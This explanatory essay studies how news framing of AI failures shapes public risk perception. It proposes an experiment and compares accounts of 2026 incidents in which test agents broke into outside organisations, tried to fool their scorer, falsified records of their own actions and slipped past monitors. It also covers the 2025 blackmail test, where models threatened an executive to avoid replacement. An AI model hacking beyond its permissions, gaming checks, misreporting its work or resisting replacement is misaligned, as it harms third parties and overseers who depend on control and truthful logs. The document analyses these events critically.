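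If these differences work as described, a first story about a contained AI failure would raise perceived risk rather than lower it. Describing the failure as a sign of vulnerability would raise it more than describing it as a sign of resilience, though the gap might be smaller than for hurricanes. With repeated stories, or with failures that people already expect, the hurricane pattern would return and harmless incidents would start to reassure people. Most steps in this argument rest on one study or none, and the failed bomb counts against it, since that threat was also deliberate and in another place.

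### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this with five groups, each reading a passage of under a hundred words. Everyone would first read that a chain of clinics uses an AI agent to write medication reminders and text them to patients overnight. The rest of the passage would differ by group.

| Group | What participants read next |
|---|---|
| No incident | The chain has 40 clinics and sends most of its reminders at 2 a.m. |
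| Bare facts | One night the agent wrote 9,000 reminders with ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. No message reached a patient. |
| Barrier held | The bare facts, and then: A filter that compares every dose with the patient's prescription had blocked them all. |
| Luck held | The bare facts, and then: The clinics had no check on outgoing messages, but the phone company's network happened to be down. |
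| Luck held, harm made vivid | The same account of luck, and then: One reminder was for Ruth, 71, who lives alone and takes whatever dose the message gives. Ten times her dose can cause fatal bleeding. |

The shorter texts would need some neutral padding, so that length doesn't explain the results.

Comparing people who read the bare facts with people who read about no incident would show whether news of a contained AI failure reassures people, as the dry riverbed did in Milan, or alarms them. Comparing the luck and working-barrier versions would show whether readers use the most informative fact in the story, which is what stopped the failure. Comparing the bare-facts group with both of those groups would show what people assume when a reporter doesn't yet know what stopped it.

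Only the two luck groups read about the same failure and the same escape, so comparing them comes closest to testing framing alone. The vivid text must describe only harm that would have happened, whereas the alarming hurricane text seems to have mentioned real damage. If the vivid description of harm to Ruth has no effect, but a sixth group that reads about a patient actually injured in another town becomes more worried, then the earlier vulnerability effect was probably a response to real damage.

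Participants should answer separate questions about how likely such an agent is to harm someone in the next year, how bad the harm would be, and how worried they feel. Separate answers would help resolve the disagreement over likelihood, severity and feeling that the hurricane, Milan and Florida studies left open. One question should ask for a number, such as how many clinic chains out of 1,000 with the same agent will injure a patient this year. In the worked example, the right answer after a lucky escape was twice the right answer after the filter held. Comparing the ratio between the two groups' answers with that two-to-one ratio would show whether people give luck enough weight, but not whether either group's estimate is accurate.

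The other outcomes would be trust in the company, willingness to sign up for the reminders, and support for particular rules. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 in their second experiment because many people were already near the top of shorter scales, and sliders would be wise here too. At the end, participants should say what stopped the messages, since anyone who can't remember that luck stopped them can't have weighed it. Asking the main questions again two weeks later would show whether any effect outlasts the survey.

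The effect to look for should be small. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations would move a group from 50% to about 56% above a given level of worry, which matters for public opinion but is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting it between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 700

or 3,500 in all. Hou and colleagues discarded about 9% of their responses because people failed a reading test, so the researchers would need to recruit nearly 3,900.

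If the researchers preregister three main comparisons and apply a strict correction for them, they need about 930 people per group, rather than 700, to keep the same chance of detecting the effect. If vividness adds only 0.11 standard deviations, about what Ward's study implies, a study with 700 per group would detect it only slightly more than half the time. The effects on newcomers and on people who follow AI would have to differ by about 0.30 standard deviations for the study to detect the difference reliably, even with the sample split evenly between them. A result of zero would still be useful, because its 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.10 would rule out an effect as large as the one in Milan.

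One story about clinics couldn't represent all AI failures. Researchers could also write the five versions for two other incidents, such as an agent that misdirects payments and one that breaks into another company's system, and randomly assign participants to an incident as well as a version. Estimating the average effect across incidents would require few extra participants, but comparing incidents would require many more. The sample should also match the adult population on age, education and politics, since people who take online surveys for money are often younger and better educated.

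Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, paying 3,900 people for ten minutes each would cost about $10,700, so money is not the obstacle.

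## How were the AI break-ins of summer 2026 described?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is to compare accounts of real incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government body each reported that AI models had attacked real organisations during its own tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI and Anthropic each later published a second account that differed from the first.

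### The events

Developers test how well a model can hack to learn what safeguards it will need. In a common test, the model has to break into a practice computer and bring back a hidden piece of data called a flag. Developers switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to measure what it can do without them. The test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

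On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a group of its models had got out of such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face had announced five days earlier that an AI agent had attacked it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that the models were its own.

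Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's Claude models had broken into three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

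The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, then published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. In 10 of its 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer rejected it.

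Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins of their own, which CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On 9 September, Anthropic published a second assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that the fault lay partly with the models and not only with how people had set up the tests.

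### Five accounts side by side

| Account | What went wrong | What limited the harm | Luck | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Models fixated on a test, with safeguards reduced | Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents | No mention | Similar attacks as capable models spread |
| Anthropic, 30 July | A misconfigured test, and models that took real systems for part of it | The software library's security systems; one model stopping by itself | No mention | A risk that tighter controls and alignment work can overcome |
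| AISI, 4 August | A persistent agent, a hard and sometimes broken task, and open internet access | Human reviewers, and a shutdown within an hour of the alert | A "narrow" margin in several cases | Success by a more capable agent |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Misaligned models, monitors that weren't running, and early signs that didn't reach the right people | Some agents declining to join; an alert on 19 July | No mention | "Real loss of control" |
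| Anthropic, 9 September | Biased reasoning and recklessness, in a misconfigured test | The narrowness of what the models were trying to do | One model's stopping "may have been a lucky outcome" | More severe harm than Anthropic had expected from known faults, though probably not in ordinary use |

None of these accounts purely describes a close call or safeguards that worked. OpenAI's first account, in July, called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", but it was more reassuring about detection, saying that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity. The August account gave the dates. The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, about eight weeks before the company connected its models to the attack, another OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.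 The July statement was true but left out this timeline.

Both companies also offered reassurance based on safeguards that were not running at the time. Anthropic said in July that the filters on its released models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI said in August that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This information is somewhat useful to customers, because those safeguards protect the products they buy. But the safeguards did not stop these break-ins, and testing them afterwards on a known attack is easier than catching the attack as it happens. In the engineers' terms, neither company's barriers held, and the first barriers that did belonged to Hugging Face and the software library.

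AISI's account comes closest to describing both the close call and the safeguards that worked. AISI said that it had found no real-world harm, and that in several cases the margin rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also said, fairly, that it had caught the agents through its own procedures. But the agents had been acting since 25 July, and the alert on 28 July came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the test. One agent's use of an anonymity network triggered the alert. An agent that had sent its data by a more ordinary route might have continued for longer.

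### How Anthropic's story changed in six weeks

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and instructions around a model in a test. Anthropic reasoned that people had told the models they were in a simulation, the models kept writing that they were in one, and their task in the test was to attack a simulated company.

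In September Anthropic took this back, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results it had received, without the rest of the history, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

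The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account. The research model that stopped on realising its target was real was the newest of the three, and Anthropic had offered this, with caveats, as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. Under the rule in the earlier worked example, a safeguard that has worked once has a one in three chance of failing next time. But when researchers replayed the episode, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, which puts the chance above one in two. A reader who took the July account as news of a safeguard that worked would have been too optimistic, and could not have known this from the facts available in July.

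The July ranking of the models held up poorly too. Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was the only one that kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real. In September it was most worried about Mythos 5. It judged Opus 4.7 less harshly because that model had been open about the target being real, and because hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Part of the hopeful trend still held. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic called that rate concerning, and warned that a simulation might not predict what models do on the real internet.

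Some of the changes simply added facts. In July, the worst harm Anthropic had identified was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. According to the September account, the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The first search had missed a set of test records and so did not find the fourth incident, from January, in which a version of Claude broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

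The July account's claim about safeguards mostly held up. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and a separate system in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated, much as the July account had.

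It would be unfair to call the July account spin, because Anthropic published it six days after identifying the incidents, said it might need updating, and later corrected it prominently. A company that waits until it understands an incident leaves everyone else uninformed for weeks. Still, the error favoured the company, as might be expected in a first account by an interested party. AISI's descriptions also became more severe over time. Its August title referred to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", and its follow-up of 23 October, listed on AISI's blog, referred to "alignment failures". If people's first reactions tend to last, as they did in the reactor experiment, many readers will have kept the mildest version.

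### Six runs out of how many?

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which sounds reassuring. In September the company searched a much wider set of about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and confirmed four incidents in seven runs, or about one run per 69 million records. The rate was far lower, even though the models hadn't become safer and the number of known incidents had gone up.

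AISI's figures are a better measure than Anthropic's of how often a model attacks outsiders when it can, because every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were ones in which Claude could have reached the internet, but the company didn't say in how many the connection was live and the task hard enough to lead a model to look elsewhere. AISI's overall rate was 10 in 122, or 8%, and it wrote that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended. But nine of the ten attacks involved Mythos 5, which had only 43 runs, a rate of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did it once in 35 runs, and the other five models never did in a combined 44.

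Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used the less flattering figure of 9 in 43 (21%) and said that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both rates are correct. A reporter asking whether tests of this kind are usually uneventful should use 8%. One asking about Mythos 5 should use 21%, and warn that some of the tasks were faulty and that one test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

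### "Escaped", "hacked" and "unplanned"

Journalists' descriptions of the incidents ranged from catastrophe to clerical error, and several of their words fit one incident but not another. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past the software separating them from the internet, so the title of TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) is accurate. Claude's internet connection was already open, and Anthropic said that none of its models had deliberately tried to escape. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose and stressed that they had not broken out of anything.

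In *KI-Modell Claude brach drei Mal aus Testumgebung aus und hackte echte Firmen*, Arends (2026) told readers of the Austrian newspaper Kurier that Claude had broken out of its test environment three times and hacked real firms. Arends was right about the hacking but wrong about the breakout. The article's summary instead understated the events by calling them *Sicherheitspannen*, or security mishaps. That term fits the open connection, but not what the models did once they had it, which took up to 34 hours a run and a good deal of effort.

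Kurier's *Gefährlicher Test* (2026), published the same day, had two headlines. The one shown in links said that Anthropic's AI had "secretly" entered databases, and the one on the page said that it had hacked companies "unplanned". "Secretly" suggests that the model was hiding, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The two companies Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. "Unplanned" is true of Anthropic's staff, who didn't know about the attack, but the model had planned it at length.

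The same ambiguity affects the word "accidentally". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally exploited Hugging Face", and used a similar phrase for AISI a few days later. "Accidentally" is reasonable in both sentences because the organisation is the subject. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire's (2026) SecurityWeek report on Anthropic's October assessment, makes the model the subject, and adding "accidentally" there would change the meaning. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-sounding language hardly affected whom readers blamed, so the choice of subject may matter less for opinion than for accuracy.

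Some calm wording left out the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* continues with "that reached the open internet", which harms nobody, but the models then broke into other people's systems. Sometimes calm and alarming wording appeared on the same page. In Dunton (2026), the headline *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* appears above a line saying that the models "went rogue".

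*KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), from the Austrian tabloid Heute, is at the far end. It told the story of the booby-trapped package under a headline that translates as "AI out of control: Viennese man prevents digital inferno", followed by "That was close". This is strictly a resilience story, because somebody prevents the disaster, but the imagined disaster is so large that the headline is surely meant to alarm. Heute also credited the man with discovering the package and warning of it, while Anthropic wrote that the library's own security systems had removed it automatically. Both could be true if his warning led to the removal, but readers get opposite answers about whether a safeguard worked or someone happened to be paying attention.

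### How large was the inferno?

The package is the only case in which an outsider tried to estimate the harm that could have followed. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked the library's public records and found that the library had quarantined the package within 18 minutes, not the hour or so that Anthropic had reported. The package was downloaded 19 times that day, while the genuine software with a similar name was downloaded 778,243 times. Hakan suggested that if 1% of the people downloading the genuine software had installed the fake by mistake, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of login details within a day.

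The 1% was an illustration, and the recorded downloads are a better starting point. The package was downloaded 19 times in 18 minutes, which would come to about 1,500 downloads over a full day at the same rate. Anthropic described login details leaking from one of the 15 systems that ran the package, and the same proportion of 1,500 would be about 100 stolen logins. That may be too high, since some of the early downloads came from automated scanners that check new packages, and these don't keep coming all day. It could also be too low if the model had found a way to promote the package. A hundred stolen logins would be a serious breach for the companies concerned, and each could lead to more, but the total is well short of 7,800 and would not be an inferno.

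### Were these near misses?

The break-ins were mostly not near misses, because a near miss stops before any harm is done. At Hugging Face, agents obtained private data and login details for several internal systems. In Anthropic's cases, models took data from one company, deleted records and entered a security firm's database. These break-ins did limited but real harm, like the forty messages that went out in one version of the clinics' night, even though they happened during tests.

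The phrase "warning shot" became popular for the Hugging Face attack, but it implies a deliberate miss, and the attack hit a company, whose staff had to reconstruct what the intruder had done. OpenAI used the phrase in August, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used it a few days later. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one.

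The phrase does fit if the disaster is a bigger one. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a week later they had it on a research cluster inside OpenAI. Someone intent on damage could presumably have done far more with that access. The harm was limited partly because the agents had a narrow aim, satisfying the test's scorer, and Anthropic said much the same of its models in September. Nobody had given the agents narrow aims to protect against break-ins, so by Sklet's definition those aims don't count as a barrier. They are closer to luck, and they offer little reassurance about an agent with a broader task or one that a person directs at a target.

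Some of the restraint may have come from training, which is a deliberate safeguard. A few of OpenAI's agents read what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join in, and at least one sabotaged a transfer of private data. But others with the same training dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. A safeguard that works in only some copies of a model is a poor one when hundreds of copies are running and sharing what they find.

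AISI's case is the best candidate for a true near miss, because it found no harm and the most serious attempt failed. Maintainers review code to catch bad contributions, so the one who refused this code was a barrier, though a human one. A member of the public who suspected the malicious code followed good practice by opening it inside a sealed environment, but AISI had no reason to count on that person. Describing the episode as resilience would leave out whether a busier maintainer would have approved the code.

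### What outside investigators have published

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published one investigation of these incidents, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

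Two of their findings go beyond OpenAI's first account. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and were looking for a general way to fool it. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers checked contained small falsifications. OpenAI's blog post of the same day did not mention this. The falsifications may be the most important detail in either account for a reader deciding how far to trust a company's reconstruction from its logs.

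The researchers described the investigation's limits at length. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, leaving out the earlier signs in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records. They don't know why so many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so it is unclear how much Hugging Face's defences helped end the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers said they had noted any important removals.

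OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They admitted that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some judgement calls. They stood by their conclusions. But vulnerability and resilience accounts differ in emphasis and tone, so even the independent version of the Hugging Face story was partly negotiated.

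METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in September. The agreement gave METR wide access to records and staff and had an initial term of eight weeks, which the two could extend. In the meantime, METR has published its president's written testimony to the US Senate on AI agent incidents and, in October, a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. AISI said in August that it also intended to work with METR on an outside review.

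### What the public made of it

Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups were unaware of the Hugging Face attack after several weeks of coverage, which suggests that the news hadn't reached many people. Newspapers' choice of words can't have reassured or alarmed many of these participants. The July groups probably can't serve as a baseline, because OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and Engagious ran the groups late that month.

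An opinion poll that asked the same questions in June and October could show whether people's views of AI's danger changed over the summer, but not whether the word "escaped" affected those views more than "misconfiguration" did. Five organisations reported break-ins within about two months, the same outlets used both kinds of wording, and other news about AI continued. A poll would come closer to isolating the effect of wording if it also asked people what they remembered of the incidents, especially what they thought had ended them. Researchers could then compare people who recalled that a maintainer rejected the code with people who recalled only that an AI had gone rogue, although the two groups would probably have differed in their views of AI to begin with.

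## When does stressing vulnerability become exaggeration?

Some of the alarming claims in coverage of the 2026 break-ins were false, such as that Claude had broken out of its test environment. Exaggeration is harder to identify, because every sentence in an account can be true and still leave readers more afraid than they should be. A workable definition is that an account exaggerates if an ordinary reader would conclude from it that the danger is greater than the evidence shows. Vulnerability framing doesn't have to do this. For example, someone who reads that only a phone fault stopped the clinics' messages would be right to conclude that the clinics check their messages too late.

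A test that Anthropic ran in 2025 is a good case to practise on, because the company published the set-up and results in detail and everyone agrees that the threats in the test reached no real person.

### A threat inside a fictional company

Anthropic first mentioned the test in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's own report on how the model behaved in testing). Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published that June, describes it more fully. The model played "Alex", an agent that could read and send email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. It learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, a goal the company's leaders were abandoning.

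The researchers then removed the other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that any replacement for Johnson would make the same decision. The researchers also rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Across 16 models from several developers, the median rate was 79%, though four models were at 15% or below. When the model had no instructed goal and its replacement had the same priorities, Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86% of runs, but the median fell to about 32%, and seven models were at 6% or below. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

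### Five checks on an alarming account

One sign of exaggeration is that a test finding is presented as a real event. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, mentioned a fictional test in the summary under the headline, but anyone who read only the headline would have pictured a real engineer. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, also left out the test, though the article explained it carefully. An AFP story in Fortune (2025) mentioned stress tests in its headline but opened with Claude having "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", and gave the caveat about extreme scenarios only after quoting two experts. Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, turned a rate from one invented scenario into a forecast about the reader.

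Incident monitors can distinguish potential harm from actual harm. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the blackmail coverage as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the harm was plausible but hadn't happened. The entry's title, however, reads as if an incident had occurred.

People also leave out the set-up when they retell test findings. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, hired a human on the website TaskRabbit to do it and pretended to be visually impaired. Researchers had told the model to hire someone and had supplied the account, a false name and a credit card. However, the model came up with the lie about its eyesight itself, and the worker was a real person,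 so an accurate version would still be somewhat unsettling. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and added, "This has already happened." Quanta Magazine matched this to a test by Apollo Research, which had instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton gave a different source, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, but in either case the copying had happened only in a test.

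An account can also exaggerate by misstating what stopped the harm. On the numbers in the earlier worked example, writing "only luck" when a filter blocked the clinics' messages would make the agent seem about twice as dangerous as it is. Heute's "digital inferno" headline may have done something similar by crediting one alert man rather than the software library's own security systems.

Counting the steps between what happened and the disaster in the headline also helps to identify exaggeration. Suppose an advocate writes that the clinics' agent "nearly killed 9,000 people". For all 9,000 to die, the network would have had to stay up, and every patient would have had to read the message before a correction arrived, follow it despite the label on the bottle, and bleed to death. If, to invent some figures, 60% read it in time, 10% of those followed it and 5% of those bled seriously, there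 would be 27 serious bleeds (9,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05). Twenty-seven people in hospital would be a scandal, so the advocate has no need to exaggerate.

Readers also need to know how often nothing happened. The blackmail headlines left out the control runs, in which there was no blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gave the rate as "up to 96%". That was the highest rate for any of the 16 models, in a scenario the researchers had tuned to produce blackmail.

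Researchers have made this mistake as well as journalists. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. The trainers noted impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, without counting how often the animals signed at random. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything a chimp called Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

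The last check is on words for motives. In May 2026, Siddell (2026) told GB News readers in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* that Claude had turned evil from reading too much science fiction and had acted "in a desperate bid". The experiment supports a more modest statement about motive. The behaviour changed when the researchers changed the circumstances, so it's fair to write that models blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement. It doesn't support calling the models evil or desperate. Anthropic said it was unclear how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning about what was good for the company, or from suspicion of the set-up.

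### Did the study itself exaggerate?

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, thought that the research invited some of this coverage. Their main objection was that scenarios built to elicit unethical behaviour can show that a model is capable of it, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. They also doubted that "scheming" was the right word for a model receiving two conflicting instructions and following the wrong one. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after reading that another is better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity, because the behaviour seems menacing partly as a result of the cover story.

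They also objected to the language, including Anthropic's phrase about models being willing to "intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Playing a harmful role convincingly doesn't make a model likely to cause harm, just as playing a gangster doesn't make an actor likely to hurt people.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this. *Agentic misalignment* opens with a note that the people and companies in it are fictional, and Anthropic wrote that it had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". It said that putting the affair and the shutdown side by side might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses a detail because it is there. It knew of no cases of agentic misalignment in real use. The BBC reported from the system card that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of avoiding replacement, such as pleading with decision-makers, when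 the scenario allowed them.

The researchers had replies to other criticisms. They had tuned the prompts on Claude, but most other developers' models behaved similarly. The control runs partly answer the complaint that this field lacks controls, although they don't test whether a harmless dilemma produces the same wavering. In the version without an instructed goal, Opus 4 and eight other models still attempted blackmail in at least a quarter of runs, which weakens the explanation that those models were merely obeying orders.

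Anthropic also offered evidence that the artificial setting might have understated the problem. It asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned the model to believe that the situation was real or that it was a test. The runs in which it wrote "this is real" may differ in other ways from the runs in which it didn't, and, as Anthropic noted, what a model writes may not match whatever drives its behaviour. The same figures imply that the model blackmailed someone in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, depending on what it did in the 13.8% where it didn't clearly say which it believed. Adding one paragraph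 that asked the model to think about its situation therefore brought the rate far below 96%. The headline figure seems to depend heavily on the prompt, though a company wouldn't want an email agent that blackmails people in even 16% of difficult situations.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, replied more bluntly to the general charge, telling AFP, "We're not making anything up." The legal scholar Peter Salib went further in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), treating the results as support for worries about rogue AI that people had long confined to science fiction. That headline fails the first check, although the word "simulations" comes straight after it. It refers to a version of the scenario that Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", in which the model could cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die.

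Anthropic's later wording seems about right. In a 2026 follow-up, it wrote that further experiments were "not real-world incidents" but that it considered them "early warning signs". By then it had also attributed the original blackmail to models learning from online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. This supports the critics' view that the model was playing a role. That is only slightly reassuring, because an agent with a real email account sends a real threat whether or not it is playing a role. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical that AI has goals of its own, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about role-playing systems with access to someone's bank account.

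### The same faults in calm accounts

Each of these faults has a counterpart in resilience framing. Saying "it was only a test" can be as misleading as leaving the test out. In an essay, Quanta Magazine concluded that there was no reason to fear AIs tricking people to avoid shutdown unless "we tell them to". That conclusion fits the Apollo Research test, where the instructions were extreme, but not the version of Anthropic's experiment in which models had no instructed goal. Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Quanta Magazine also had to correct its first description of how the researchers had guided GPT-4, so a debunking can get facts wrong too.

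Calm accounts can also give credit to a safeguard that barely works. When Anthropic added a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail by Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37% of runs. A writer could accurately report that a simple instruction cut blackmail by more than half, without mentioning that the model still disobeyed it in more than a third of runs.

The fault is clearest when a report praises a safeguard that nobody has tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing its hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a step up over earlier models and a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn, who covered the results for the site Digit, AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.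 That leaves open whether good defences would hold, though a reader might easily take it to mean that they do.

### Are the companies' warnings advertising?

Quanta Magazine also asked why a company would voluntarily make its product sound frightening, and suggested that this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Mythos Preview raised the same suspicion. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was praising a model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, reported that some people thought such a model could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while others thought small, freely available models could do much the same with the right set-up. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered a complaint that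 his explainer had been too alarmist, and put the odds at "50/50".

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equal to Mythos Preview and that its release had caused no catastrophe. For exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It traced the belief that the models were equal partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

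The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme that gave organisations access to Mythos Preview also included up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

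So Anthropic's warning was well founded on one count and unproven on the other, whatever its motives. A company can sincerely believe a warning, profit from it and be right. Finding out whether it's right requires evidence from outside the company, which is what Epoch AI looked for.

The usual reply to the charge that warnings are marketing is that they cost companies money and attract scrutiny. Anthropic held back a product that people wanted to buy. In the AFP story, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety said that deceptive behaviour could hinder adoption if it became very common. Simon Goldstein, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, proposed suing AI companies whose systems cause harm, the sort of proposal companies invite by publishing their models' misbehaviour. The reply has limits, because free credits cost the seller less than their face value, and restricting a product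 to chosen customers can make it look more desirable.

The charge of marketing is much stronger against some warnings than others. "Our model is dangerously good at hacking" is also a boast, since the same skill is useful to anyone securing software. "Our model blackmails people" describes a defect, and a year of headlines about blackmail is unlikely to have helped sell email assistants. People who suspect marketing should scrutinize warnings about what a model can do more than a company's reports that its model misbehaved.

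### What does exaggeration cost?

The best-known field study of the cry-wolf effect, the common fear about stressing vulnerability, found little sign of it. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter conducted with 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran.

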